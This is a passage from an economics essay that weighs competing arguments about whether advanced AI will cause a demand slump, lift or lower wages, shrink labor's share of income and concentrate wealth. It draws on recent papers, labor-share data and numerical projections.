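The outcome then depends on how owners hold political power. If the owner who makes the twelfth good decides policy, they choose a tax just high enough for people to buy it. If the government cannot collect that much, the same owner may prefer to restrict AI so that skilled workers keep their pay. If owners instead compete by paying politicians, the producers of basic goods, which people buy even without the tax, outbid the rest and the tax falls to zero. These producers might even try to block AI if they expected it to bring a high tax.

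Saint-Paul leaves out the owners' own purchases, on the grounds that owners are too few to matter to any mass-market producer. This assumption is reasonable for a washing machine maker, but it does little to show whether the whole economy would shrink, because owners can buy other things.

### The 1929 comparison

A crash in share prices could cause a slump without any layoffs beforehand. Nersisyan and Wray (2026), in *Plutonomy—the AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis*, argue that the US economy depends too heavily on investment by seven large technology companies and on spending by people made rich by those companies' shares. Many of these people borrow against their shares instead of selling them. The investment and the consumer spending both rely on high share prices, so a crash would reduce both at once.

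Nersisyan and Wray rely on *The Great Crash*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's account of the 1929 crash. In the late 1920s productivity rose while wages hardly moved, and the top 5% received about a third of all personal income. Growth therefore depended on investment and luxury spending, and when investment slowed, other demand was too weak to replace it. Investment trusts had also pushed up share prices by buying one another's shares. Nersisyan and Wray see the same pattern in technology companies that invest in AI start-ups by giving them credits for cloud computing. The start-ups spend the credits with the same companies, so the arrangement raises both the start-ups' apparent value and the companies' revenue.

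The comparison is more convincing about how the boom is financed than about what would follow a crash. At 1 to 3 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, a 50% fall in stocks would cut consumer spending by roughly 1% to 3% of GDP. AI investment was about 2% of GDP in early 2026. If all of it stopped as well, the direct loss would be 3% to 5% of GDP, before counting defaults and further job losses. That would be a severe recession, but the loss would be much smaller than the fall in GDP after 1929, which Nersisyan and Wray put at half.

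They also explain why the 2008 crisis did not become a depression. Tax payments fell automatically as incomes fell, the government spent about $800 billion on relief, and the Federal Reserve lent huge sums to keep banks from failing. Those defenses still exist. Nersisyan and Wray warn that the government is ill-prepared for the next crisis. They may be right, but their warning is a prediction about politicians and does not follow from how unequal spending is.

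### Citadel's reply

Two days after the Citrini memo appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published a rebuttal by the strategist Frank Flight. Flight points out that if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, so output cannot surge while total demand for it collapses.

This is a good objection to "ghost GDP". In the first part of the story, technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centers and other equipment, so the growth reflects actual spending. But accounting does not rule out the later part, because by then real GDP is falling.

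Flight also argues that AI was not spreading fast enough to cause mass layoffs. Job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and the share of people who used AI at work every day had been stable. If companies tried to automate everything at once, they would also drive up the price of computing until some workers were again cheaper than AI. This evidence is from February 2026 and cannot show what companies will do with much better AI.

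Flight thinks a sustained slump would require five things at once: much faster AI adoption, almost complete replacement of labor, no government response, little new investment and no limit on computing. These conditions are closer to what a permanent slump would need. An ordinary recession requires less, and can start when a few percent of workers lose their jobs.

### Investment, interest rates and government spending

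CitriniResearch anticipated the reply that investment would make up for the lost demand. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The AI spending replaces wages in the company's running costs, and total spending falls by $15 million.

But someone receives all of the pay that employees lose. Of the $30 million, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million becomes profit, or lower prices for the company's customers. Suppose the employees would have spent 95% of their pay, or $28.5 million, and the people who now receive the $30 million spend 40% of it, or $12 million. Demand falls by $16.5 million unless somebody borrows or uses the savings to build something. Spending on data centers and power plants could easily make up the difference while companies expect AI to be profitable.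 If falling sales made them doubt it, they might stop building when the economy most needed the spending.

Central banks can encourage investment by cutting interest rates. Lower rates can raise total spending without bringing back the product manager's job, as long as they lead someone to build a house or a factory. In the memo, rate cuts fail because cheaper loans cannot make human work valuable again, but this confuses jobs with demand. The more serious difficulty is that rates cannot go far below zero, but the ten-year rate in the memo falls only from 4.3% to 3.2%.

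Investors were not expecting a shortage of demand before the memo came out. *Verif-AI-ng the Macro Consensus* (Flight, 2026) surveyed Citadel's institutional clients and found opinion shifting toward the view that AI would push bond yields up. If that is right, companies want to borrow more than savers want to lend, which is the opposite of the shortage the memo describes.

The government could also replace the lost spending. A 5% fall in consumption would be a little over 3% of GDP, and according to the memo, deficits reached 15% during the pandemic. In the story, federal revenue runs 12% below forecast because the government mainly taxes work, and Congress cannot agree on what to do. Disagreement in Congress seems a more plausible obstacle than a lack of money, at least for the first few years. If lost wages never came back, the government would eventually have to tax capital or AI instead.

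### Falling prices

Citadel also argues that AI lowers costs, so prices fall and people can buy more with the same income. This helps anyone whose income holds up, but it does much less for people with large debts, because their payments don't fall with prices.

A household with an income of $60,000 and mortgage payments of $24,000 has $36,000 left for everything else. If prices and pay both fall by 10%, its income is $54,000 and it has $30,000 left. At the lower prices, that buys what $33,300 used to buy, so the household is 7% worse off even though its pay fell no faster than prices. Nersisyan and Wray make the same point about the 1930s, when wages and prices fell considerably and debtors had to sell assets to meet their payments. Falling prices are therefore a good reply only if they come from cheaper production and pay does not fall with them.

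### Where the owners' income goes

The dispute turns on what owners do with the income that workers lose, and the writers assume very different things about it:

| | What owners do with the extra income |
|---|---|
| CitriniResearch | Buy more AI, but too little to replace the lost wages |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Spend none of it on the industry's product |
| Saint-Paul | Buy too little to matter to mass-market producers |
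| Nersisyan and Wray | Spend and invest heavily, until share prices fall |
| Citadel Securities | Spend it, reinvest it, pay it out or pay it in tax |

Citadel's assumption is the most realistic over several years, because unspent profits can be invested as long as there is anything worth building. The pessimists have a stronger case over a few quarters, because a company can dismiss staff in a week but a power plant takes years to build.

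The data on the top tenth cannot be used to predict what owners would do, but they help in estimating the size of the initial shock, which depends on how much of the group's spending comes from pay. The table shows how much total consumer spending would fall if AI cut the top tenth's pay by 20% and the spending supported by that pay fell in proportion.

| Top tenth's share of spending | If three quarters of it comes from pay | If one quarter of it comes from pay |
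|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 45.8% (Moody's) | 6.9% | 2.3% |

The source of top earners' money matters more than their disputed share of spending. A January commentary in Fortune (2026) claimed that the biggest spenders are spending paper gains, not wages. Consistent with this, Fortune (2025) reported that retail sales had held up despite weaker job growth, while the wealth of top earners surged.

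That may be true of much of the recent growth in spending, but it is unlikely to be true of the total. In 2017 interest and dividends came to less than a third of the top tenth's disposable income, and most of the rest was pay and profits from their own businesses. Even on Zandi's figures, stock gains could explain only a little over a third of the growth in the top fifth's spending in the year to early 2026. So CitriniResearch is probably right that most of the top tenth live on what they earn, and a large cut in their pay would hurt sales badly at first.

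Rising share prices would not make up for it. Suppose the memo's product manager has $300,000 in shares, and their value doubles while her pay falls from $180,000 to $45,000. The highest recent estimate is that people spend an extra 4 cents a year for each dollar of gains. At that rate, she would spend an extra $12,000 a year, but she would lose $135,000 a year in pay. Most of the gains from AI would go to people who own far more shares than she does, so total demand would depend on what they did with the money.

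## The view that wages and prices will spread the gains

In the Citrini memo, the product manager's new job pays a quarter of what her old one did, but some economists expect most workers to do better. They argue that as machines make more things cheaply, whatever still needs people becomes relatively scarce, so the pay for doing it rises. They add that everyone also gains as a customer, because machine-made goods cost less. Trammell and Patel agree that this happened in the past, when more tools, such as hammers, made each worker's labor more valuable. The disagreement is about whether it will continue.

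### An economy of coats and care

Suppose 100 workers can each make one coat a day or look after one patient for a day. Half make coats and half look after patients. A coat and a day of care each cost $100, and every worker earns $100 a day. At equal prices, people buy equal amounts of both. Then somebody builds machines that make coats without workers.

If the machines make only 50 coats a day, some workers keep sewing, so a day's pay still buys one coat or one day of care. Workers gain nothing, and the machines' owners get all the extra output. Once the machines make more than 100 coats a day, nobody needs to sew, so all 100 workers move into care, and every further coat raises the value of care relative to coats. A day's pay still buys a day of care, but it now buys more than one coat.

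How much more depends on how readily people substitute extra coats for care. The table measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which economists also use for capital and labor.

| Elasticity between coats and care | Wage, 500 coats a day | Labor share | Wage, 5,000 coats a day | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (people insist on care) | 25 coats | 83% | 2,500 coats | 98% |
| 1 (people spend half on each) | 5 coats | 50% | 50 coats | 50% |
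| 2 (people happily swap) | 2.2 coats | 31% | 7.1 coats | 12% |

In the last row, owners receive 88% of all income, yet a worker's pay buys seven times as many coats as before. Pay can therefore rise even as labor's share of income falls.

Lower prices spread some of the gains. In the middle row, if pay stays at $100 a day, making 500 coats a day lowers the price of a coat to $20, which also helps a pensioner whose income is fixed in dollars. But how much people gain depends on what they buy, and poor households have mostly faced higher inflation than rich ones since late 2022. The example also assumes that every coat maker can immediately become a competent carer.

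### Higher wages with a lower labor share

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, gets the same combination from a model of the whole economy in which firms use ordinary capital, workers and AI. Ordinary capital accounts for 33% of output. AI receives 20.6% of the rest, which leaves workers with 53% of output. The elasticity of substitution between workers and AI is 2.

With working hours and ordinary capital fixed, the effects of 1% more AI reduce to two short formulas:

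change in wage = 0.206 × (1 ÷ elasticity − 0.33)

change in labor share = −0.206 × (1 − 1 ÷ elasticity)

At an elasticity of 2, 10% more AI raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labor share by 1.03%, or about half a percentage point. Yango splits the wage effect into a 1.38% gain from higher productivity and a 1.03% loss from the displacement of workers. The table applies the formulas to other elasticities, keeping AI's share at 20.6%.

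| Elasticity between workers and AI | Wage, after 10% more AI | Labor share, after 10% more AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3.4% | +2.1% |
| 1.3 | +0.9% | −0.5% |
| 2 (Yango's choice) | +0.35% | −1.0% |
| 5 | −0.3% | −1.6% |
| Perfect substitutes | −0.7% | −2.1% |

The labor share falls whenever the elasticity is above 1, but the wage falls only when it is above about 3.03.

Yango calls an elasticity of 2 between capital and labor a cautious choice, because most estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest one cited is about 1.3. But those estimates describe machines in general, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. Past machines needed people to run them, so they are a poor guide to machines that might not.

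In another respect the model is less favorable to workers than it could be, because the 3.03 threshold depends on ordinary capital staying fixed. If investors respond to AI by building more offices and power plants until the return on ordinary capital is back where it started, the same production function gives a rising wage at any elasticity short of perfect substitution. That result needs land and energy to expand along with everything else, and Yango's model leaves both out.

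### Can labor's share fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may greatly increase capital's share of income. But Albrecht says the share can reach 100% only under one of two extreme conditions: machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital keeps growing forever relative to the number of workers.

Trammell and Patel's argument relies mainly on the second condition. Investors add machines only while the return covers both their impatience, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year, and the value that machines lose. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model is better. If it loses 30% a year and savers want 3%, each new machine must earn more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return ever drops below that, accumulation stops. In Albrecht's middle scenario, the capital share climbs to 50%, 60%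 or even 70% and then settles. He thinks Trammell and Patel skip this possibility.

The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. A machine becomes obsolete because a newer one does more for the same money. If new machines do 40% more work per dollar each year, owners who spend a constant $100 a year get 40% more machine work every year, although the dollar value of their machines hardly changes. If machines and workers are gross substitutes, this growth in machine work is enough to push labor's share toward zero. If progress stops, obsolescence stops too, and the return investors need drops to physical wear plus impatience, perhaps 8%.

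Albrecht is still right on the broader point that diminishing returns to anything machines cannot make, such as land, would stop the accumulation at some level, and a share of 70% is a very different outcome from 100%. The outcome also depends on how patient savers are. Albrecht assumes that people spend their money once returns fall below a fixed level, whereas Trammell expects the few who never stop accumulating to end up with most of the wealth.

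### Who pays a capital tax

Albrecht also argues that the global capital tax Trammell and Patel recommend would hurt workers as long as people still earn wages. Savers who want a certain return after tax will invest less until the return rises to that level. Machines become scarcer, so firms pay more to use them and less to the people who work with them. A worldwide tax keeps people from avoiding it by moving capital abroad, but they can still avoid it by not saving.

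Suppose a $100 machine has to earn $12 a year, $8 to cover wear and $4 for the saver. If the government takes half of the saver's return, the machine has to earn $16 to leave the saver with the same $4. In a standard model where capital receives a third of income, the economy ends up with fewer machines, and wages fall by 13%. Even if the government gives workers all of the revenue, they are nearly 3% worse off than before the tax.

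Albrecht's claim that workers lose more when machines replace them easily isn't quite right for a small tax. The fall in wages depends on capital's share of costs, while ease of replacement mainly determines how much capital disappears and how little revenue is left to hand out. When capital gets a third of income, a 1% rise in the cost of using machines lowers wages by about 0.5%. When it gets two thirds, wages fall by about 2%. An AI boom would therefore strengthen Albrecht's conclusion for a slightly different reason, by raising capital's share.

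All of this describes the long run. Existing machines would still be there after the tax began, so at first their owners would pay most of it. Trammell and Patel also aim to reduce concentrated ownership in a world where wages hardly matter, and a tax that lowered wages a little might still do that.

### Low-paid workers since 2020

The official spending shares barely moved between 2000 and 2023, even as the internet and smartphones came into wide use at work, which gives the optimists some support. But the official data are least reliable for the very rich, and earlier computers could do only a small part of what people do at work.

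The fastest recent gains for low-paid workers came during the pandemic. From January 2020 to September 2022, real hourly pay rose 6.4% at the 10th percentile, the wage that a tenth of workers earn less than, but fell 0.7% at the median and 2.7% at the 90th percentile, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Pandemic-Related Shifts in Low Wage Labor Markets*. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) calculated in *The Unexpected Compression* that this narrowing of the pay gap reversed a quarter or a third of the rise in wage inequality over the previous four decades, depending on the version of the paper.

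Autor and colleagues attribute the change to a shortage of workers. Young people without degrees left badly paid jobs for better ones, and their old employers had to compete to keep staff. Most of the gains went to people who changed employers. In *The recent compression of US wage inequality*, Aboobaker and Skott (2025) also treat conditions in labor and goods markets as an influence on the distribution of wages.

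This is good evidence that pay at the bottom responds quickly when workers are scarce, which is part of the optimists' case, but it doesn't show that machines create the scarcity. If AI pushed office workers into low-paid jobs, as in the Citrini story, workers for those jobs would be less scarce, and the same mechanism would push pay down.

The gains have lasted. Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* finds that the narrowing of the wage gap is even clearer after adjusting for workers' age, education and gender, though real wage growth at the bottom seems to have slowed in 2025. Bank of America's figures for its own customers show pay growth at the bottom picking up again by July 2026.

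### The labor share in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all income earned in producing the country's output. This figure comes from Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The article says 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The official annual series, FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, shows that the share was below half in 1929 itself:

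| Year | Employees' pay and benefits, share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 (peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2019 | 53.3% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

So 2026 would be the first such year since 1929, not the first on record. The result for 2026 is not certain yet. According to Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, the share was 50.4% in the second quarter, and on these figures the two quarters average exactly half.

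BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8, gives a separate measure, by which labor received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour rose 2.4% and hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7%.

Hourly pay therefore grew a little under a third as fast as productivity. In Yango's model the wage grows a quarter as fast, so the economy looks a lot like the case in which workers gain but owners gain much more. This does not prove that AI is the cause. BLS adjusts pay for consumer prices, which can rise faster than the prices of what businesses sell, and one year's figures are noisy.

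The share also began falling long before AI could explain it. It dropped by almost five points between 2000 and 2022, partly during the same years as the big raises for low-paid workers. The pace since then is more suggestive of an AI effect. The share fell 0.8 points in the three years to 2025, then another 1.3 points by the third quarter of 2026.

Some of the income share that workers lost did not go to company owners. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that rental income grew 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68%. Much of that rental income is the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. ITIF attributes the growth to too little housebuilding. This weakens the claim that owners of capital are taking everything, but it does little to help tenants, whose rents have risen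 faster than their pay.

### Where the mechanism stops

The process ends when a machine can do the remaining work, whatever percentage of jobs has been automated by then, since pay could be very high for the last task that still needed people. In the coat economy, suppose somebody invents a machine that looks after patients and rents for 20 coats a day. Unless patients prefer a person, no carer can now charge more than 20 coats a day. As the machine gets cheaper, the carer's wage falls with it. Likewise, in Yango's model, when AI and workers are perfect substitutes, a worker earns what it costs to rent the AI that does the same job.

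If the rent falls to one coat, workers are back where they started and the owners have everything else. The wage doesn't have to fall further as long as people can still buy cloth and sew for themselves. But it would if machine owners bid up the price of land, energy and materials, the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Albrecht expects the economy to remain short of that point for a long time, so there will still be wages to tax or subsidize and education will still be worth paying for. He does not claim to know how easily machines will replace people or how much customers will still want human services.

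Innes McFee of Oxford Economics expects AI to add jobs at the bottom and the top of the pay scale and perhaps to cut them in the middle. In his firm's modeling, Pringle reports, AI adoption levels off because AI cannot replace people in physical trades. McFee says AI could eventually bring rich and poor closer together by making low-skilled workers more productive and raising their real wages, but that this may not happen even within ten years. The forecast assumes that robots will not learn trades such as plumbing and wiring in that time, which may not hold.

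## What spending data can and cannot forecast about wealth under advanced AI

People on every side of the argument about AI and demand cite how much the top tenth of earners spends today. Even if economists agreed on that figure, it would not be enough to forecast who will own the economy once machines do most of the work. A small projection shows what else they would need to know.

Suppose the top tenth owns 80% of an economy's capital and earns 30% of its wages, and the other nine tenths save nothing. If capital receives 40% of all income, the top tenth gets 0.8 × $40 of capital income and 0.3 × $60 of wages out of every $100, or $50. If automation then raises capital's share to 80%, the top tenth gets 0.8 × $80 + 0.3 × $20, or $70.

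| Out of every $100 of income | Before | After, top tenth still saves 30% | After, top tenth saves 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth's income | $50 | $70 | $70 |
| Top tenth's saving | $15 | $21 | $42 |
| Top tenth's spending | $35 | $49 | $28 |
| Everyone else's income and spending | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| Top tenth's share of spending | 41% | 62% | 48% |
| Top tenth's share of new saving | 100% | 100% | 100% |

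The starting figures are roughly realistic. The top tenth probably receives about half of income before tax, and its 41% share of spending is just above the 30–40% that the evidence supports. The example leaves out taxes and benefits, which would lower that 41%.

After automation, the top tenth's share of spending could be 62% or 48%, depending only on how much that group saves. If it saved 70%, its share would stay at 41%, and spending data alone would show no change.

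The lower spending share also goes with faster concentration of wealth. Suppose capital is worth four years of income, the two grow together, and the other nine tenths start with 20% of the capital and never sell any. Their share falls to 10% in about 13 years if the top tenth saves 30% of its income, and in about 7 years if it saves 60%.

Ownership also cannot be inferred from spending. A rise in the top tenth's share of spending from 41% to 48% could mean that capital's share of income reached 80% and the top tenth doubled its saving rate, or that capital's share reached only 54% and saving habits stayed the same. The other nine tenths would get 30% of income in the first case and 43% in the second.

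Whether they are better off than before depends on growth, which the table does not include. Their share of each $100 of spending drops from $50 to $30, so they end up with more only if output grows by more than 67%. If output doubles, they have $60, a fifth more than before.

### What the richest do not spend

Nobody has a good record of how people's saving changes as they become enormously rich. Indirect evidence comes from how quickly households thin out toward the top of the consumption, wealth and income distributions. *Consumption, Wealth, and Income Inequality* (Gaillard, Hellwig and colleagues, 2023) measures this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same American families for years. It fits Pareto curves, which BLS also uses for the biggest spenders. A lower shape number for the curve means a longer tail.

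| | Shape | Households above a high threshold that are also above twice that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | just over 3 | about 12% |
| Labor income | 2.2 | 22% |
| Wealth | 1.4 | 38% |
| Capital income | 1.2 | 44% |

More than a third of households worth over $10 million are worth over $20 million, but only about one in eight households spending over $200,000 a year spends over $400,000. BLS assumes a Pareto shape parameter of 2 for its top spenders, which attributes more spending to them than these estimates would. The estimates come from surveys, which reach few of the very richest households, although Gaillard and colleagues tried to adjust for that.

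As in the United States, spending is less concentrated than wealth in surveys from Australia and six euro-area countries, Hu (2026) found in *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models*. Only the Australian, German and Italian gaps passed Hu's strictest tests.

Hu also gives a formula for turning a shape into a share. If a whole population followed one Pareto curve, the richest fraction *p* would have

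p^(1 − 1/shape)

of the total. At a shape of 3 the top 1% does 4.6% of the spending, and at 1.5 it does 21.5%. For the top tenth the results are 21.5% and 46%, which happen to be close to the CE and Moody's figures. This is a coincidence and no evidence for either, because the formula works badly below the very top. At a shape of 1.5 it gives the top tenth 46% of wealth, when the actual share is 71%.

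These shapes imply that the fraction of their wealth people spend each year shrinks toward zero as they get richer, which conflicts with the common assumption that rich people spend at least some fixed fraction. If rich households all spent at least 3%, every household worth over $100 million would spend over $3 million, so at least as many households would spend over $3 million as are worth over $100 million. The same would have to hold after multiplying both amounts by ten, any number of times. But with shapes of 1.5 for wealth and 3 for spending, each tenfold increase cuts the number of wealthy households to about a thirtieth and the number of big spenders to a thousandth. Eventually there are too few big spenders for every wealthy household to be spending 3%. The same argument applies to any other fixed fraction.

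In most standard models, the share of each additional dollar that people spend does not fall to zero as they get richer, because they save only to pay for their own later consumption. Hu calls this problem the "Pareto trap". Gaillard and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the rich also enjoy being wealthy for its own sake or for the sake of their heirs. In *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, Ma and Toda (2025) show that if the pleasure of extra wealth fades more slowly than the pleasure of extra consumption, this share does fall to zero, and spending grows only as a power of wealth below one.

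The power that relates spending to wealth is the shape parameter of the wealth distribution divided by that of the consumption distribution. Hu's round figures for the United States give 1.5 ÷ 3, or one half, so a family 100 times richer than another spends ten times as much. Hu's estimates for other countries range from 0.39 to 0.72, which would mean between 6 and 28 times as much.

So if AI made the largest fortunes four times larger, their owners' spending might only double. This prediction goes beyond the evidence, because it uses differences between families today to predict what one family would do as it got richer. But it agrees with the Fed estimate that the top fifth spends less than a cent of each extra dollar of wealth. The main evidence against it is the 1990s boom, when the top fifth's saving rate fell as its stocks rose in value. Still, for gains as large and lasting as those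 in the projection, the column in which the top tenth saves more looks like the better guess.

### A share that follows the stock market

Another weakness of Moody's estimate as a guide to future wealth is that it moves with the stock market. This is partly because the residual method assigns most share sales to the rich, which makes them appear to spend more.

If the top fifth sold $300 billion of shares in corporate buybacks and kept all the money in the bank, its actual spending would not change. But the method, using 1998 ownership shares, would add $95 billion to the group's estimated spending, raising its share of the total by 0.4 percentage points. It is unclear whether the method's income shares include capital gains. If they do, a boom would also raise the estimate through those gains.

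The top tenth's measured share of spending is sensitive to stock prices, which makes it a poor basis for forecasting who will own the machines. If AI stocks lost half their value next year, that share would probably fall, but the top tenth would still own the same fraction of the companies. Its future income from them would depend on that fraction and on the companies' profits.

### Whose spending, and in which country

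Membership of the top tenth by income can change, and most of its current members live mainly on pay. If capital's share of income rose to 80%, many professionals with few investments would drop out, and shareholders who now have modest incomes would replace them. The group's share of spending could then rise while most of its present members became poorer, as they do in the Citrini story. A ranking by wealth would follow the owners of capital more closely, so Horwich's suggestion of tracking spending by wealth matters even more for forecasting than for settling today's figure.

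Nearly all the figures are also American, and the United States is unusual because so many owners of AI companies live there. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country, such as the United Kingdom, that buys its AI from abroad. In the model, the foreign owner collects a license fee worth about an eighth of the country's output, and foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of its capital. If the fee grows as AI takes over whole jobs, they end up owning almost all of it. Spending in such a country could look fairly equal while ownership moved abroad.

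Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that the effect on residents would be the same if the gains went to AI systems acting on their own behalf.

### Services that cost little or nothing

Spending totals record what people pay, and AI may widen the gap between that and what they get. Suppose a family used to pay $1,500 a year for a tutor and a tax preparer, and now gets much the same help from a $240 subscription. Its recorded spending falls by $1,260, unless it spends the difference on something else, in which case the total stays the same although the family consumes more. A price index could correct for this, but only if statisticians treated the subscription as the same service as the tutor and tax preparer.

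An AI subscription costs everyone the same, so a family that could never afford a tutor may gain the most from it. If so, spending shares would make the gap in living standards look wider than it is.

The low prices may not last, however. Growiec and colleagues think AI companies are probably undercharging deliberately to grow quickly. Wossnig cites reports that OpenAI spends well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue, so investors are in effect paying part of its customers' bills. In a mature market with few sellers, the companies could raise their prices. The subscription also improves the family's life without increasing its claim on the AI company's profits.

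### Simulated economies with little work

Unlike spending data, a simulation can track saving, returns and ownership directly, but its results depend heavily on the modeler's assumptions. Wossnig's simulation has 2,000 households, and machines end up doing about 95% of the tasks. When the AI owners live in the same country as everyone else and the government does nothing, the Gini coefficient of wealth settles at 0.63. An income tax that pays for a basic income lowers it to 0.58, while a wealth tax of 2% a year lowers it to 0.15.

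With the basic income, poorer households have more to spend every year, but the distribution of wealth barely changes. Someone who looked only at these households' spending might conclude that the gains from automation had spread.

The wealth tax result is too optimistic to take literally, because the state receives shares at book value and its demands never push prices down. Wossnig treats it as an upper limit. The 0.63 isn't a forecast either, since it is lower than the present US figure of about 0.75. The model's top tenth owns 53% of wealth, compared with 71% in the United States. The most important factor in the model is how much returns differ between households, which purchase records don't show. If the typical difference from the average is 3 percentage points, the top 1% owns 12% of wealth. At 5 points it owns 24%, and at 7 points 39%.

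Wossnig's model also cannot show whether concentrated gains would destroy the demand they depend on. It assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and that investment absorbs whatever households don't spend, which rules out the kind of slump that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas or CitriniResearch describe.

Bayraktar's model shows that total consumption can also be misleading. In the more hopeful of its two scenarios, automation raises total consumption by 18% and the capital stock by 63%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less because their pay drops and they own almost nothing. In the other scenario, total consumption falls by about half.

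The two scenarios differ in several assumptions, and Bayraktar has no direct estimate for some of the most important, such as how fast AI makes existing equipment obsolete. At the same level of automation, assuming that AI helps low-skilled workers move up, rather than making it harder, nearly doubles total consumption in the pessimistic scenario.

### Habits from an economy that needed workers

Both models take their assumptions about saving from economies in which most people worked. Since Nicholas Kaldor in the 1950s, economists have often assumed that people spend more of their wages than of their profits. Households in Wossnig's model spend 85% of labor income and 35% of capital income. Ignoring spending out of wealth, saving would rise from 35% to 55% of income as capital's share went from 40% to 80%, even if those spending rates stayed the same. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway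 to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), whether automation can sustain itself depends on whether this kind of saving covers the cost of the next round of machines.

It is hard to know whether today's saving habits would last under advanced AI. Much ordinary saving is wages set aside for retirement, and people without wages would have none to set aside. The rich might also find new things to want, as Trammell expects, and save less than these models assume.

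Growiec and colleagues show in a formula why the past is a poor guide here. They measure inequality by the variance of incomes, and each kind of income contributes to it in proportion to the square of its share of total income. If capital's share rises from 40% to 80%, its weight rises from 0.16 to 0.64, while the weight of wages falls from 0.36 to 0.04. Differences in pay explain much of today's distribution of income and spending, but they would then contribute very little to inequality.

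Like Trammell and Patel, Growiec and colleagues expect full automation to send nearly all income to the owners of capital. But they assume that each kind of wealth stays as unequally divided as it is now, so they do not predict an ever-widening gap.

### Transfers are a political choice

In the projection, the other nine tenths could keep their $50 even if output did not grow. The government would have to tax the top tenth's $70 at 29% and give the $20 raised to everyone else. Spending data from 2026 cannot show whether a future government would do that.

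Current spending figures already reflect benefits funded by today's taxes, which fall mostly on work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the maximum revenue from labor taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100%. They would replace labor taxes mainly with consumption taxes. A consumption tax at a constant rate does not discourage saving, because savers pay the same rate when they or their heirs spend the money.

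How soon that happens depends on the top tenth's saving rate, which also makes the spending data hard to interpret. In the projection, households spend $79 of every $100 if the top tenth saves 30%, and $58 if it saves 60%. A tax that takes a fifth of spending would raise $15.80 in the first case and $11.60 in the second. If some of the rich never spend the money, as the evidence on the tails suggests, some of the tax will never be collected.

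Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems use a growing share of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Consumer spending would then make up a shrinking share of the economy, and a tax on it would raise too little. They recommend taxing the AI systems' capital instead. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year.

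Opinion on transfers is divided. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarizes a survey in which 37% of economists and 48% of the public supported a universal basic income. In the same survey, 14% of economists and 57% of the public supported a job guarantee.

### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also reports direct forecasts of wealth from the same survey, which covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to one scenario, rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts.

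| | Latest figure | 2050, as they expect | 2050, after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth's share of wealth | 71.2% (2023) | 75% | 80% |
| Labor share | 55.5% (2025) | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Yearly GDP growth | | 2.5% | 3.5% |

The top tenth last owned 80% of US wealth in 1939. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the growth rates would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 under rapid progress than under the economists' ordinary forecast. The median household would also be richer, but by only 7%, so on these numbers most of the extra output would go elsewhere.

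We can apply the projection's arithmetic to these forecasts by assuming that the top tenth still earns 30% of wages and using its share of wealth as a proxy for its share of capital. Under rapid progress, its share of income rises from 48% to about 58%. If it saves 30% of its income throughout, its share of spending rises from 40% to 49%. If its saving rate climbs to 52%, its share of spending stays at 40%, while wealth becomes as concentrated as it was before the Second World War.

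In their written explanations of their wealth forecasts, the economists most often cited the shift of income from labor to capital, past trends in wealth, tax policy, and who owns AI systems and the patents and data behind them. Consumer spending was not among the main themes.

Forecasts varied widely. The superforecasters expected a wealth share of only 75% in 2050 even after rapid progress, and AI specialists expected labor's share to fall to 40%. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. The survey closed in February 2026, so its forecasts don't account for later progress in AI.

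### Better indicators

The projection depends mostly on capital's share of income, and BLS publishes the remainder, the labor share, every quarter. The usual figure for capital's share is *gross*, meaning it counts the money needed to replace worn-out equipment as owners' income. This matters more with AI because computing hardware loses value quickly. Wossnig assumes that it depreciates by 18% a year and robots by 5%.

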